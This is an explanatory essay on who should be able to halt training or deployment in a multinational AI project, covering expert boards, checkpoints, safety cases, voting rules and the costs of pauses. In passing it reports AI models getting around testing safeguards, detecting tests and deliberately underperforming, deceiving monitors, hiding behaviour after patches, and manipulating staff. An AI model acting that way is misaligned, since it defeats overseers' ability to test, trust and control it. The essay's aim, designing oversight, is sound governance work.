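# Who should be able to stop a joint AI project: independent safety boards or member governments

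## Joint AI projects and the power to stop them

In a joint AI project, several governments together fund and oversee the building of advanced AI. These governments are the project's *member states*, and they vote in its council. The country where the project's computers are located is the *host state*. At some point the project's scientists and engineers will want to train a bigger model than any before it, or to put a finished one to use, and someone will think the step too dangerous. The drafters of the project's charter have to decide in advance who can block such a step. They could give this power to the member states themselves or to an *expert board*, whose members are chosen for their knowledge and take no instructions from the governments or the staff they oversee.

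Building AI together is a small and unusual part of international AI governance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international bodies might do. One is developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and others include safety research, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Members of a joint project have to restrain themselves while owning the model and wanting its benefits, whereas a standards body judges models that belong to others.

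### Why governments might build together

Most countries take part in joint AI projects to depend less on the United States and China. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that a group of them can keep some freedom of choice. In Paris in December 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should therefore invest where it is most dependent (*8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Hürriyet Daily News).

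A country in the lead has less obvious reasons to share. The best precedent is probably Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recounts its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had the technology and the money to build the network alone, and no ally was pressing it to share. It chose a joint system mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system on other countries would have undermined. It also needed those countries to build ground stations or to allow them. The allies gained access to the technology and a say in running it. Forethought sees a similar bargain in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI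 that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The United States would get allied talent and more legitimacy, and the allies would get access and influence. Forethought grants that the military uses of AGI matter more than those of the satellites did, which gives a leading state a stronger reason to keep control.

Another reason to build AI jointly is safety. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility whose members would forbid everyone else to train models above a set amount of computing power. With this worldwide monopoly, the consortium would have no rival to beat and could take its time. It would first try to match existing models with ones it could prove safe, expand slowly if that worked, and stop building if it did not. They left open whether such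 a ban is politically feasible. Ho and colleagues were less enthusiastic about joint building as a safety measure. They rated setting standards a "yes" as a way to ensure safe development, and developing frontier AI a "maybe".

These opposing motives affect how governments will react when a project is refused permission to proceed. Those that pool their computers to catch up with the United States and China will see every refusal as putting them further behind, while those that have secured a monopoly so that they can go slowly will mind much less. A drafter should know which kind of project the charter is for before copying another project's rules.

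### What exists in late 2026

One venture of the catching-up kind comes close to the definition. On 2 December 2026, seven European states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment. The laboratory is a non-profit with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says the laboratory will start operating in the second quarter of 2027, with the goal of building frontier models. By comparison, the AI supercomputer LUMI-AI,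 which will stand in Finland, costs €388 million. Six countries and EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, are paying for it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*.

EFAI has seven members and no monopoly, so it is very different from the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues had in mind.

The autumn's other agreements concern research or the oversight of models that companies build. In September, leaders and ministers of some twenty countries, with the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Neither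 the United States nor China had signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he hoped to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a plan to use AI for scientific discovery, widen researchers' access to computing and try new ways of funding science (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which covers shared evaluation and incident reporting.

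Some of the companies now want restraint too. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI called for limits on how powerful AI may become, and Anthropic called for frontier development to proceed in step with safety measures. Supporting limits does not necessarily mean supporting a shared laboratory, though. The fuller designs for one, including the plan for a US-led "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), remain proposals.

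### Training, scaling and deployment

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Scaling* means training a model with substantially more computation than any before it. More computation has generally produced more capable models, but nobody can predict exactly which new abilities a given run will produce.

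*Deployment* means putting a model to use, inside or outside the project. A project that lets its own engineers use a new model to write code has deployed it, even if the public never sees it.

An AI model can be dangerous well before its release. Developers test a model while it is still in training, and the more realistic the test, the more the model can do to the outside world. The leaders who signed the September statement wrote that capable systems had recently been getting around testing safeguards and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Internal use adds to the risk because staff may give the model access to the project's own computers. A spy can also copy the trained model once it exists as a file, and a decision not to release the model would not affect that copy.

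Hausenloy and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion from this: they wanted constant oversight of training and the means to abort a run at signs of dangerous capabilities. They argued that audits of finished systems come too late because a model's abilities may grow quickly during training, and that states do not wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before they control it. That argument is weaker for a run on sealed computers, where the model has little to act on until someone tests it or puts it to work, but few developers train that way. The Paris signatories have moved some distance towards Hausenloy and colleagues' view, since the developers among them promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The September statement's test before deployment would leave a gap if "deployment" meant only public release.

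### Ways of saying no

A *block* is the power to prevent a training run or a deployment, alone or with others. Intelsat's founders wrote a similar power into their interim agreements. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but fourteen important kinds of decision needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. The Europeans could therefore block any of these decisions for at least sixty days by voting together.

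The power to block a project can work in two ways. Under an *approval rule*, work cannot proceed until the deciding body approves it. Under an *objection rule*, work can proceed unless that body objects. American drug law uses both. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it may generally begin human trials thirty days after filing its plan unless the agency objects. The choice of rule matters most when the deciding body does nothing. If a board is deadlocked, short of staff or waiting for new members, all work stops under an approval rule but continues under an objection rule.

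In many hazardous industries, whoever decides whether a project can go ahead judges a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator of an offshore oil platform in British waters, for example, has to show in a safety case how it controls the risk of fire and explosion. The builders of an AI model might argue that it cannot break out of its test environment, and attach the results of every attempt to make it do so. Because the builders write the safety case, the people who want permission also choose most of the evidence.

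A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve those it regulates, or one political master, instead of its mandate. An expert board would be captured if its members began approving runs because they hoped for jobs in the laboratory, or because one large government had filled the board with its allies.

An *override* occurs when governments or owners set aside the board's decision. If the board refuses a training run and the council votes to start it anyway, the council has overridden the board.

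### Deciding, appointing and overriding

People arguing about who should control AI often conflate three powers that a charter can give to different people: deciding a case, appointing the people who decide it, and overriding their decision. British monetary policy separates these powers. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate, but ministers choose most of its nine members. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury may also give the Bank directions on monetary policy if extreme economic circumstances require it. A useful answer to whether experts or politicians set British interest rates would have to cover all three powers.

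Whoever appoints a board's members can quite quickly gain control over its decisions. Suppose a joint project has a nine-member expert board whose members serve three-year terms, with three seats falling vacant each year. A council majority that dislikes the board's caution can fill six of the nine seats after two rounds of appointments. It can then change the outcome without overriding the board, which the charter still describes as independent.

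If a simple majority of the council can override any refusal by the safety board the same day, the board is in effect an advisory committee. If an override requires a large majority, published reasons and a delay, the board's refusal constrains the council even though it is not final.

The host state can physically stop a joint project, whether or not the charter gives it that power. If a joint project trained its models on a machine like LUMI-AI, the Finnish authorities could cut the electricity or send in the police, however the council had voted. They could also refuse to do so when the board ordered a halt. The board's order therefore depends on someone with physical control of the machine being willing to carry it out.

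### The possible answers

There are serious arguments for both independent safety boards and member governments. Experts on a board may be better judges of whether a model is dangerous, and they may find it easier to resist pressure to hurry because they face no election and no rival power. Governments, unlike a board, answer to their citizens, and they control the territory, money and force needed to enforce a decision.

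A charter can let the expert board decide, let the council of governments decide, require both to consent, or let the board decide subject to the council's override. In a hypothetical comparison, the board and the council each wrongly allow one in five dangerous runs and wrongly refuse one in five safe runs, and their mistakes are independent. If the council has an override, it reconsiders every refusal.

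| Answer | A run goes ahead if | Dangerous runs allowed | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts decide | the board agrees | 5 in 25 | 5 in 25 |
| Governments decide | the council agrees | 5 in 25 | 5 in 25 |
| Both must consent | the board and the council agree | 1 in 25 | 9 in 25 |
| Experts decide, subject to override | the board agrees, or the council overrides its refusal | 9 in 25 | 1 in 25 |

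Double consent lets few dangerous runs through but blocks many safe ones, while an easy override does the opposite. Which board decisions the council can override matters as much as how easily it can do so. If the council can override only the board's approvals, not its refusals, the arrangement amounts to double consent.

Real boards and councils will not err independently. Both will read the same safety case from the same builders, and if it omits the decisive test, both are likely to miss the danger. Double consent would then protect the project less than the table suggests. There is also no reason to think that experts and governments make the same mistakes equally often. How far they differ is mostly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from industries that have licensed dangerous machines for decades.

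## Deciding which steps need permission

A board can refuse only the steps that the charter requires it to approve, so the drafters must first list those steps. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew up such a list in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* for a project that the United States government would run alone, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. Her list is also a good starting point for a joint project, because it requires the scientists to produce a document and win a vote before each step. Several of her provisions assume a single government, though, and would have to change.

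Her board would consist of civilians with the technical knowledge to judge a safety case. The president would appoint them much as he appoints nuclear regulators. The board's main powers would be to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of computation, and to approve or refuse particular research uses of a model inside the project. It could also demand reports from the technical teams, and its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

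### Four checkpoints

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. In post-training, developers make the model more useful and better behaved, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. Hastings-Woodhouse sets four checkpoints. The first comes before pre-training, the second between the two stages, and the third before anyone uses the model inside the project. The fourth applies each time someone wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

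| Checkpoint | What the board can examine | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | The plan, the security of the site, tests of earlier models | The model's existence |
| After pre-training | Tests of the raw model | Training that would make it more capable |
| Before internal deployment | Tests of the finished model | Some or all use by staff |
| Each expansion of permissions | Those tests and the record of use so far | Access to the new system, data or computers |

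The board has better evidence at each successive checkpoint, but its refusals achieve less. Before pre-training, it has to judge a model that does not exist yet. When staff later ask to connect the finished model to the internet, the board has months of test results, but a refusal can no longer prevent a spy from copying the model.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams must present a safety case, and the board must approve it by a supermajority, whose size Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify. Under this strict approval rule, the project cannot move past the checkpoint if the teams cannot make the case, even if the only obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to show that such a model is safe. The board can also give partial approval, for example by letting staff use a model for safety research but not for designing its successor.

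The rule would have to specify how large an increase in effective compute counts as "a new level of computation". Hastings-Woodhouse does not give a figure for the board's approval, but she notes that AI companies had promised to test their models each time effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a fixed multiple. OpenAI's multiple was two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. A project that raised its effective compute sixteenfold would stop for approval four times with a multiple of two, twice with four and once with six. The project's own staff would calculate the increase and would have to judge how much a new algorithm contributed, so the board would need someone of its own to check the figure.

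A long run of reinforcement learning could take place between the second and third checkpoints without a vote, even though the model is acting in test environments throughout. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any such run at the frontier continues. An amended charter could require a fresh vote at fixed intervals during post-training.

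The case for the checkpoint before internal deployment looks stronger now than it did in 2025. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process before internal deployment.

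### Several governments instead of one

Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints do not include release outside the project. A joint project would have to decide about release early, because its members will want copies of the model or access to it. Once a ministry in one member state has its own copy, it can train the model further or connect it to its own systems, and the board may never find out. The charter should therefore also require permission to give a model to a member state and to release it to anyone else. These may be the hardest steps to judge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a release can take many forms and that what happens downstream is uncertain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats external deployment separately from research and internal use.

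The legal basis also has to change. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted Congress to give the board its authority by statute, but no single parliament can do that for a joint project, so the members would need a treaty or something like it. The host state would probably also have to write the board's powers into its own law, because otherwise its courts might have no grounds to make the operator obey.

She expected a government project to have a great advantage over companies because it could set a single standard for pausing without worrying that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it. That holds for a project that has absorbed its rivals, but not for one like EFAI, which has American and Chinese competitors.

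### Stopping a run in an emergency

A model may become dangerous between checkpoints. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, stop a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord. The staff member would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the run. Senior staff would take turns in this role and keep away from the model during their turn, in case it had become good at manipulating people.

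The person who stopped the run might then have an hour to justify the decision to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Only the board could end the pause, unless someone at a lower level had already resolved the concern. Hastings-Woodhouse lists resuming training among the decisions that might need a supermajority.

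Drafters should look closely at what "resolved" means here. Elsewhere she asks for a safety case to be submitted to the board before training resumes, which would require a board meeting after every false alarm. A charter could let the compliance team end a pause in the first few hours if the person who started it agrees in writing, and leave the decision to the board otherwise.

A saboteur could misuse the right to stop a run, and a project with staff from many countries has more potential saboteurs. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule under which staff could only request a pause, which the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review quickly. That would be enough if danger builds up over days, but not if a model can do irreversible harm within minutes. Nobody can rule out such rapid harm, so she regards letting staff halt a run immediately as the most cautious policy.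 A malicious pause would waste little training time, since any pause longer than an hour would need a senior person's agreement.

Staff must also be willing to use the right. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, people who are unsure what might get them fired will hesitate before stopping a training run worth millions. Hastings-Woodhouse relies on American whistleblower law to protect staff. But international organisations are often immune from national employment courts, so a joint project would need its own protections and an independent tribunal to enforce them.

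OpenAI's September guidelines also provide for an automatic pause when nobody answers a priority safety alert in time, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn.

In the American project, the president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. The order would go through the same designated colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection and couldn't be switched off remotely. A joint project has several heads of government, so its drafters must decide whether any one of them can give the order or only the council can. They must also decide whether the board may restart a run that a government stopped for reasons unrelated to technical safety.

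### Technical safety and strategic use

Hastings-Woodhouse wanted to keep the board out of foreign policy. The board would decide whether a model was safe to train or to use in a given research setting, while the government would decide what to do with the model's abilities. For example, the board could order a halt but would have no say in whether to negotiate with China afterwards. She thought a small body with control over the most powerful AI in the country would otherwise hold too much power.

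She admits there is no clear line between the two. Fear of falling behind a rival may influence how much risk a board will tolerate, even if no one mentions it. Her other example is a model the government wants to use for forecasting. The board can test whether the model invents misleading predictions. It is less clear that the board should judge whether a forecast of war might help cause one, or how an adversary would react to learning that the forecasts exist.

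The line is weakest on the choice of how much risk to accept, which she does not discuss as part of this problem. She gives that choice to the board, yet she also cites a 1983 report by the American National Research Council that separates measuring a risk from managing it, because managing it requires value judgements. Whether a cure for a disease is worth a one in a thousand chance of disaster is such a judgement, and knowledge of machine learning does not help much with it. A joint project could draw the line between measuring and managing risk. The member states would set the acceptable level of risk in advance, and the board would decide whether a particular run stays below it. The governments could still loosen the limit later, but they would have to do so openly and for every run.

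*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. It proposes a veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research, including its military uses, to be shared with the communities most exposed to those uses. Preset conditions, such as credible military integration or a breach of international law, would trigger the veto, and the proposal includes appeals and protection against retaliation. The paper's mathematical model does little to support the proposal because it assumes that a binding veto is fully enforced. Preset conditions are still a useful idea. If the members of a joint project agree that no one may use its models to select targets, an oversight body can check a proposed use against that rule without making foreign policy. That body would need lawyers and weapons experts as well as AI researchers.

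The board will also find it harder to hand strategic decisions back to political leaders when several governments are involved. In the United States, the president can settle a dispute about how a model is used. In a joint project, one member may want the model for its intelligence service while another objects. If the council cannot agree, the board will face pressure to find a technical reason to refuse.

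### Why AI has no core-damage frequency

If the member states are to set the acceptable risk, it would help if they could set it as a number, as nuclear engineers do. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the American benchmark that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A country with a hundred reactors exactly at this limit would expect one such accident a century.

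Engineers calculate the figure from how often the reactor's parts fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses outside power once in ten years, that all its backup generators then fail one time in a thousand, and that the operators fail to restore power in time in one out of ten of those cases. That chain of events would damage the core once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up all the chains they can think of and compare the sum with the limit. They know how often pumps and generators fail because thousands of them have been running for decades.

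An AI model has no such parts with known failure rates. Its abilities arise from billions of numbers that nobody set individually, and a larger model may have abilities that a smaller one lacked, so experience with earlier models is a poor guide to later ones. Its safeguards may also fail together, since a model capable of deceiving one monitor may well deceive the next. It is also unclear whether a limit should apply to each training run, each year of use or each task, and a model that performs a million tasks a day needs a very different figure for each.

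Testing the whole model does not solve the problem. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. A computer can run that many fairly easily, but the calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that models can detect when they are being tested and may deliberately perform worse, in which case 30,000 clean results would show only how the model behaves during tests.

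She still wants a separate risk-monitoring team to estimate the probability of each bad outcome at every checkpoint, though she concedes that there is no established method and that experts differ enormously. The estimates could still be useful for comparison. If the same team, using the same method, estimates that one run is five times as risky as the last, the board should ask why, even if it trusts neither figure. Anthropic's August 2026 report mostly uses words instead of numbers, grading its claims as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". If a charter required a figure below one in 10,000, the board would probably receive one supported by very little evidence.

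### What a safety case can show in 2026

Without a reliable number, the board has to judge an argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds that developers can make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would stop one, that the model can be trusted although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

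The easiest safety argument to make is that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, but it is also the first to fail as models improve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was likely low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. A project that aims to build more capable models will eventually be unable to rely on that argument.

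Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to do severe harm covertly. It argued that such harm would require both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed the model lacked the necessary abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six reviewers found when they each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They doubted that severe harm requires such stealth, citing a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 without anyone hiding anything. (Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, seems to fall short of their own threshold of $1 billion.) The safety case also did not define severe harm, or make clear whether "internal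 deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used it in deciding to deploy the model.

That review took about four months of one person's working time and covered one argument about one kind of risk. At the same rate, reviews at four checkpoints would take about sixteen months of work for each model. Five board members who meet occasionally cannot do this, so the board needs permanent staff. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that a decision to deploy or to refuse is well justified only if the person making it understands the system and the argument. By that standard, members who vote as their staff advise without this understanding are not making a well-justified decision.

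A safety case can also reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. The argument itself relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, a board should have refused permission, although the model was in all likelihood safe. Requiring developers to prove safety can therefore block safe models, and the governments that pay for the project should know this before they sign.

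Access to internal data matters as much as expertise. By November, METR had seen much more of Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though much of that evidence was open to several readings. The charter of a joint project has to say whether member states see the same evidence as the board. If they do not, a government that doubts the board's decision cannot check it.

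Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to the way AI developers use safety cases. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because the engines passed a test at the end. AI safety cases mostly rest on nobody having found a problem just before deployment. Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals for separate cases at separate stages, because the stages affect each other. This is a reason not to write a self-contained safety case for each of four checkpoints. A project could instead maintain one safety case from the first plan until it retires the model, and bring the current version to each vote. The board could then withdraw an earlier approval if a later test undermined it.

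A good safety case can currently show what the developers tested and which assumptions their conclusion depends on, but not that a very capable model is safe to the standard of a reactor or an airliner. OpenAI calls safety cases of that quality an "aspirational north star".

### How many votes

Because the evidence is uncertain, competent members will sometimes be wrong, and the voting rule determines which mistakes get through. Take a board of five. Each member recognises a dangerous run with probability 0.7 and otherwise approves it. Each approves a safe run with probability 0.8. If they err independently and three of the five must approve, a dangerous run passes when at least three members miss the danger:

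10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five members miss the danger. They add up to 16 per cent, which is the share of dangerous runs the board approves when three votes are enough. By the same method, it stops 6 per cent of safe runs. If four members must approve, only the last two terms count, so the board approves about 3 per cent of dangerous runs but stops 26 per cent of safe ones.

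If ten runs in a hundred are dangerous, requiring a fourth vote stops 1.3 more dangerous runs and 18 more safe ones, about 14 safe runs for every dangerous one. That is worthwhile if a dangerous run could cause a catastrophe, but not if it would only waste a month. This fits Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion of simple majorities for reversible decisions, such as a change in reporting rules, and supermajorities for those that may be irreversible.

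The result changes when members share a blind spot. Suppose the safety case leaves out the decisive test for some dangerous runs, so all five members approve them. Each member still recognises 70 per cent of dangerous runs overall.

| Dangerous runs that every member misses | Dangerous runs that pass with three votes | Dangerous runs that pass with four votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 17% | 11% |
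| 1 in 5 | 21% | 20% |

When one danger in five is hidden, the fourth vote adds almost no protection, yet the board still stops 26 per cent of safe runs if members' mistakes about safe runs remain independent. More checkpoints do not help either, because a danger that no one can see passes all of them. Better evidence does help, since an outside team that exposed half of the hidden dangers would cut the bottom right figure from 20 to about 10 per cent without stopping any more safe runs. Funding independent testing may therefore improve safety more than a stricter voting rule would.

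Drafters should also say whether the supermajority is a share of the seats or of the members present. If the charter requires four votes and one of the five seats is empty, the remaining four members must all agree, and they will stop 59 per cent of safe runs.

### Paying for a pause

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to require a convincing safety case, but she doubts that anyone will be able to write one for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

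Computers lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If LUMI-AI, the €388 million machine planned for Finland, lasts five years, an idle day wastes about €210,000 of its price and two idle weeks waste about €3 million, not counting electricity and salaries. On a €10 billion cluster, two weeks would waste about €77 million. Much of this waste is avoidable because other work can continue while training is paused. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused frontier training in August 2026. A joint project could use the computers to find the fault or lend them to its members' scientists, but the time lost to rivals is harder to recover.

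In the American project, one treasury would bear the cost of a pause, but in a joint project, how the members divide that cost will affect how they behave. If each pays in proportion to its contribution, the largest contributor loses most from every pause and will press hardest to end it. Private investors may also ask governments for compensation whenever the board refuses permission. The simplest protection is to budget for pauses from the start. Planning for four idle weeks a year would raise the cost of each working week by about 8 per cent, and neither the board nor a worried engineer would have to ask for money to stop work.

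The evidence teams must provide before they resume depends on why they stopped. If the model misbehaved, they should explain the cause and show that they have removed it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty patch can teach a model to hide the behaviour, so the repair should also hold up in tests that the people who made the repair have not seen. If the model has become too capable for the site's security, the teams must show that the security now matches its abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both kinds of reason for slowing down in August: a security incident during testing, and early signs that a coming model might cross the company's threshold for critical hacking ability.

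A pause should not expire by itself. If it did, members who wanted to resume would only have to keep the board from reaching a decision until the time ran out.

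## The arguments for experts and for governments

Governments that create a safety board in calm times may want to abolish it when tensions rise. Much of the case for giving an expert board the power to stop the project rests on the possibility that governments will change their minds in this way, which economists have studied for half a century.

### Why a government might tie its own hands

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that a government that always takes the best decision available can end up worse off than one that has no choice. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and it announces that it will not pay for dams. Builders know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there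 would have avoided the expense.

The government in this story is honest and plans ahead, but it faces what economists call the *commitment problem*. This problem arises when people act on what they expect a government to do, and the government then does better by breaking its word.

A joint AI project might promise not to train a model until the safety case is ready. A rival laboratory then decides whether to be careful too, and the project decides last whether to keep its promise. Suppose, for illustration, that the two sides value the outcomes like this:

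| Rival | Project | Value to the project | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | Hurries | 12 | 3 |
| Hurries | Careful | 2 | 8 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 4 | 4 |

The project gains two points by hurrying, whatever the rival has done. The rival can see this, so it hurries too, and each side gets 4 points. If a board with no interest in the race can stop the project from hurrying, the rival gets 10 points for being careful and 8 for hurrying. It is therefore careful, and the project also gets 10. The member states gain six points by giving up a power they would have wanted to use.

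This result depends on the rival valuing a win over a careful project at 8. If it valued that win at 12, it would hurry because the project was bound to be careful, and the member states would get 2 instead of 4. A rival laboratory might gain from exploiting the project's restraint, whereas nobody gains much by exploiting a central bank's. A promise to be careful only while the rival is careful would work in both cases, since the rival would then get 10 for being careful and 4 for hurrying. But someone would have to verify what the rival was doing, and members who wanted to hurry would have a reason to exaggerate the rival's haste. AI scientists on a board could not easily check such claims, because governments control the intelligence services.

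Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, used the commitment problem to explain why European governments had handed so much power to independent agencies. An elected government cannot bind its successor, so companies and other countries discount its promises. He thought expertise could not be the whole explanation, because ministries and parliaments can hire their own experts. An advisory committee is therefore enough if a drafter only wants the council to be better informed, but the case for a board with the power to block depends on the board's independence.

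Smaller members have the most to gain from that independence. Majone describes a company that has built a power station or a waterworks. It cannot move the plant, so politicians are tempted to force its prices below cost, and a company that foresees this will not build. Nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from doing this. A country that puts its chips and best researchers into another country's data centre is similarly exposed, so before it contributes, it will want to know that the largest member cannot rewrite the safety rules afterwards.

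Majone objects that if the members only promised each other by treaty to be careful, each government would apply the rules itself, and where the rules leave room for judgement, the others could not tell whether it was applying them honestly. A state that has agreed to fine polluters may go easy on its own factories, and assessing a safety case leaves at least as much room for judgement as enforcing pollution rules.

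Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules that are slow to change except in emergencies, rather than a board of experts. They suggested a two-year delay before any new rule took effect. A joint project could adopt such a delay for any weakening of its safety rules, without giving power to anyone unelected. But the rules have to be simple enough for everyone to notice a breach, as with "no run above this much computation before 2029" but not "no run without an adequate safety case." Members in a race would also be quick to declare an emergency.

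### A board more cautious than its members

A government can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people learn to expect this and raise their wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that a country can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

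In a simplified version of the model, *k* is how far the government would like to push employment above its normal level, and *w* is the weight the banker puts on inflation compared with employment. Average inflation is then *k*/*w*. Doubling the weight halves average inflation without reducing average employment, because people expect the lower figure. But a higher weight also makes employment fall further after a shock, such as a jump in the price of oil. After a shock of size *z*, the banker lets employment fall by *z* × *w*/(1 + *w*), which is half the shock if *w* is 1 and four fifths of it if *w* is 4.

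Suppose the public weighs inflation and employment equally, *k* is 2 and a typical shock is 4. The public's loss, which is the sum of the average squared misses on both goals, is 16 if the banker shares its weights, about 14 if the banker puts double weight on inflation, and 20 if the banker cares only about inflation. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

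In a joint AI project, the risk comparable to inflation is haste. In a calm year, the member states might agree to accept a one in 1,000 chance of disaster from a training run, then be willing to accept one in 100 when a rival is close behind. A board of more cautious people would feel the same pressure but give in to it less, so it would stay closer to the original limit. But it would also do harm when hurrying is right. If criminals were already using AI to attack hospitals and the next model would help defend the hospitals, such a board might refuse a run that the members would still want after calm reflection. So the members should look for people who are more cautious than they are, but who wouldn't refuse everything.

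How much more cautious the board should be than the member governments depends on how strongly they are tempted to take risks. A worldwide monopoly like the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would have little need for a board more cautious than its member governments, but a project like EFAI, which has rivals to catch, would need one much more.

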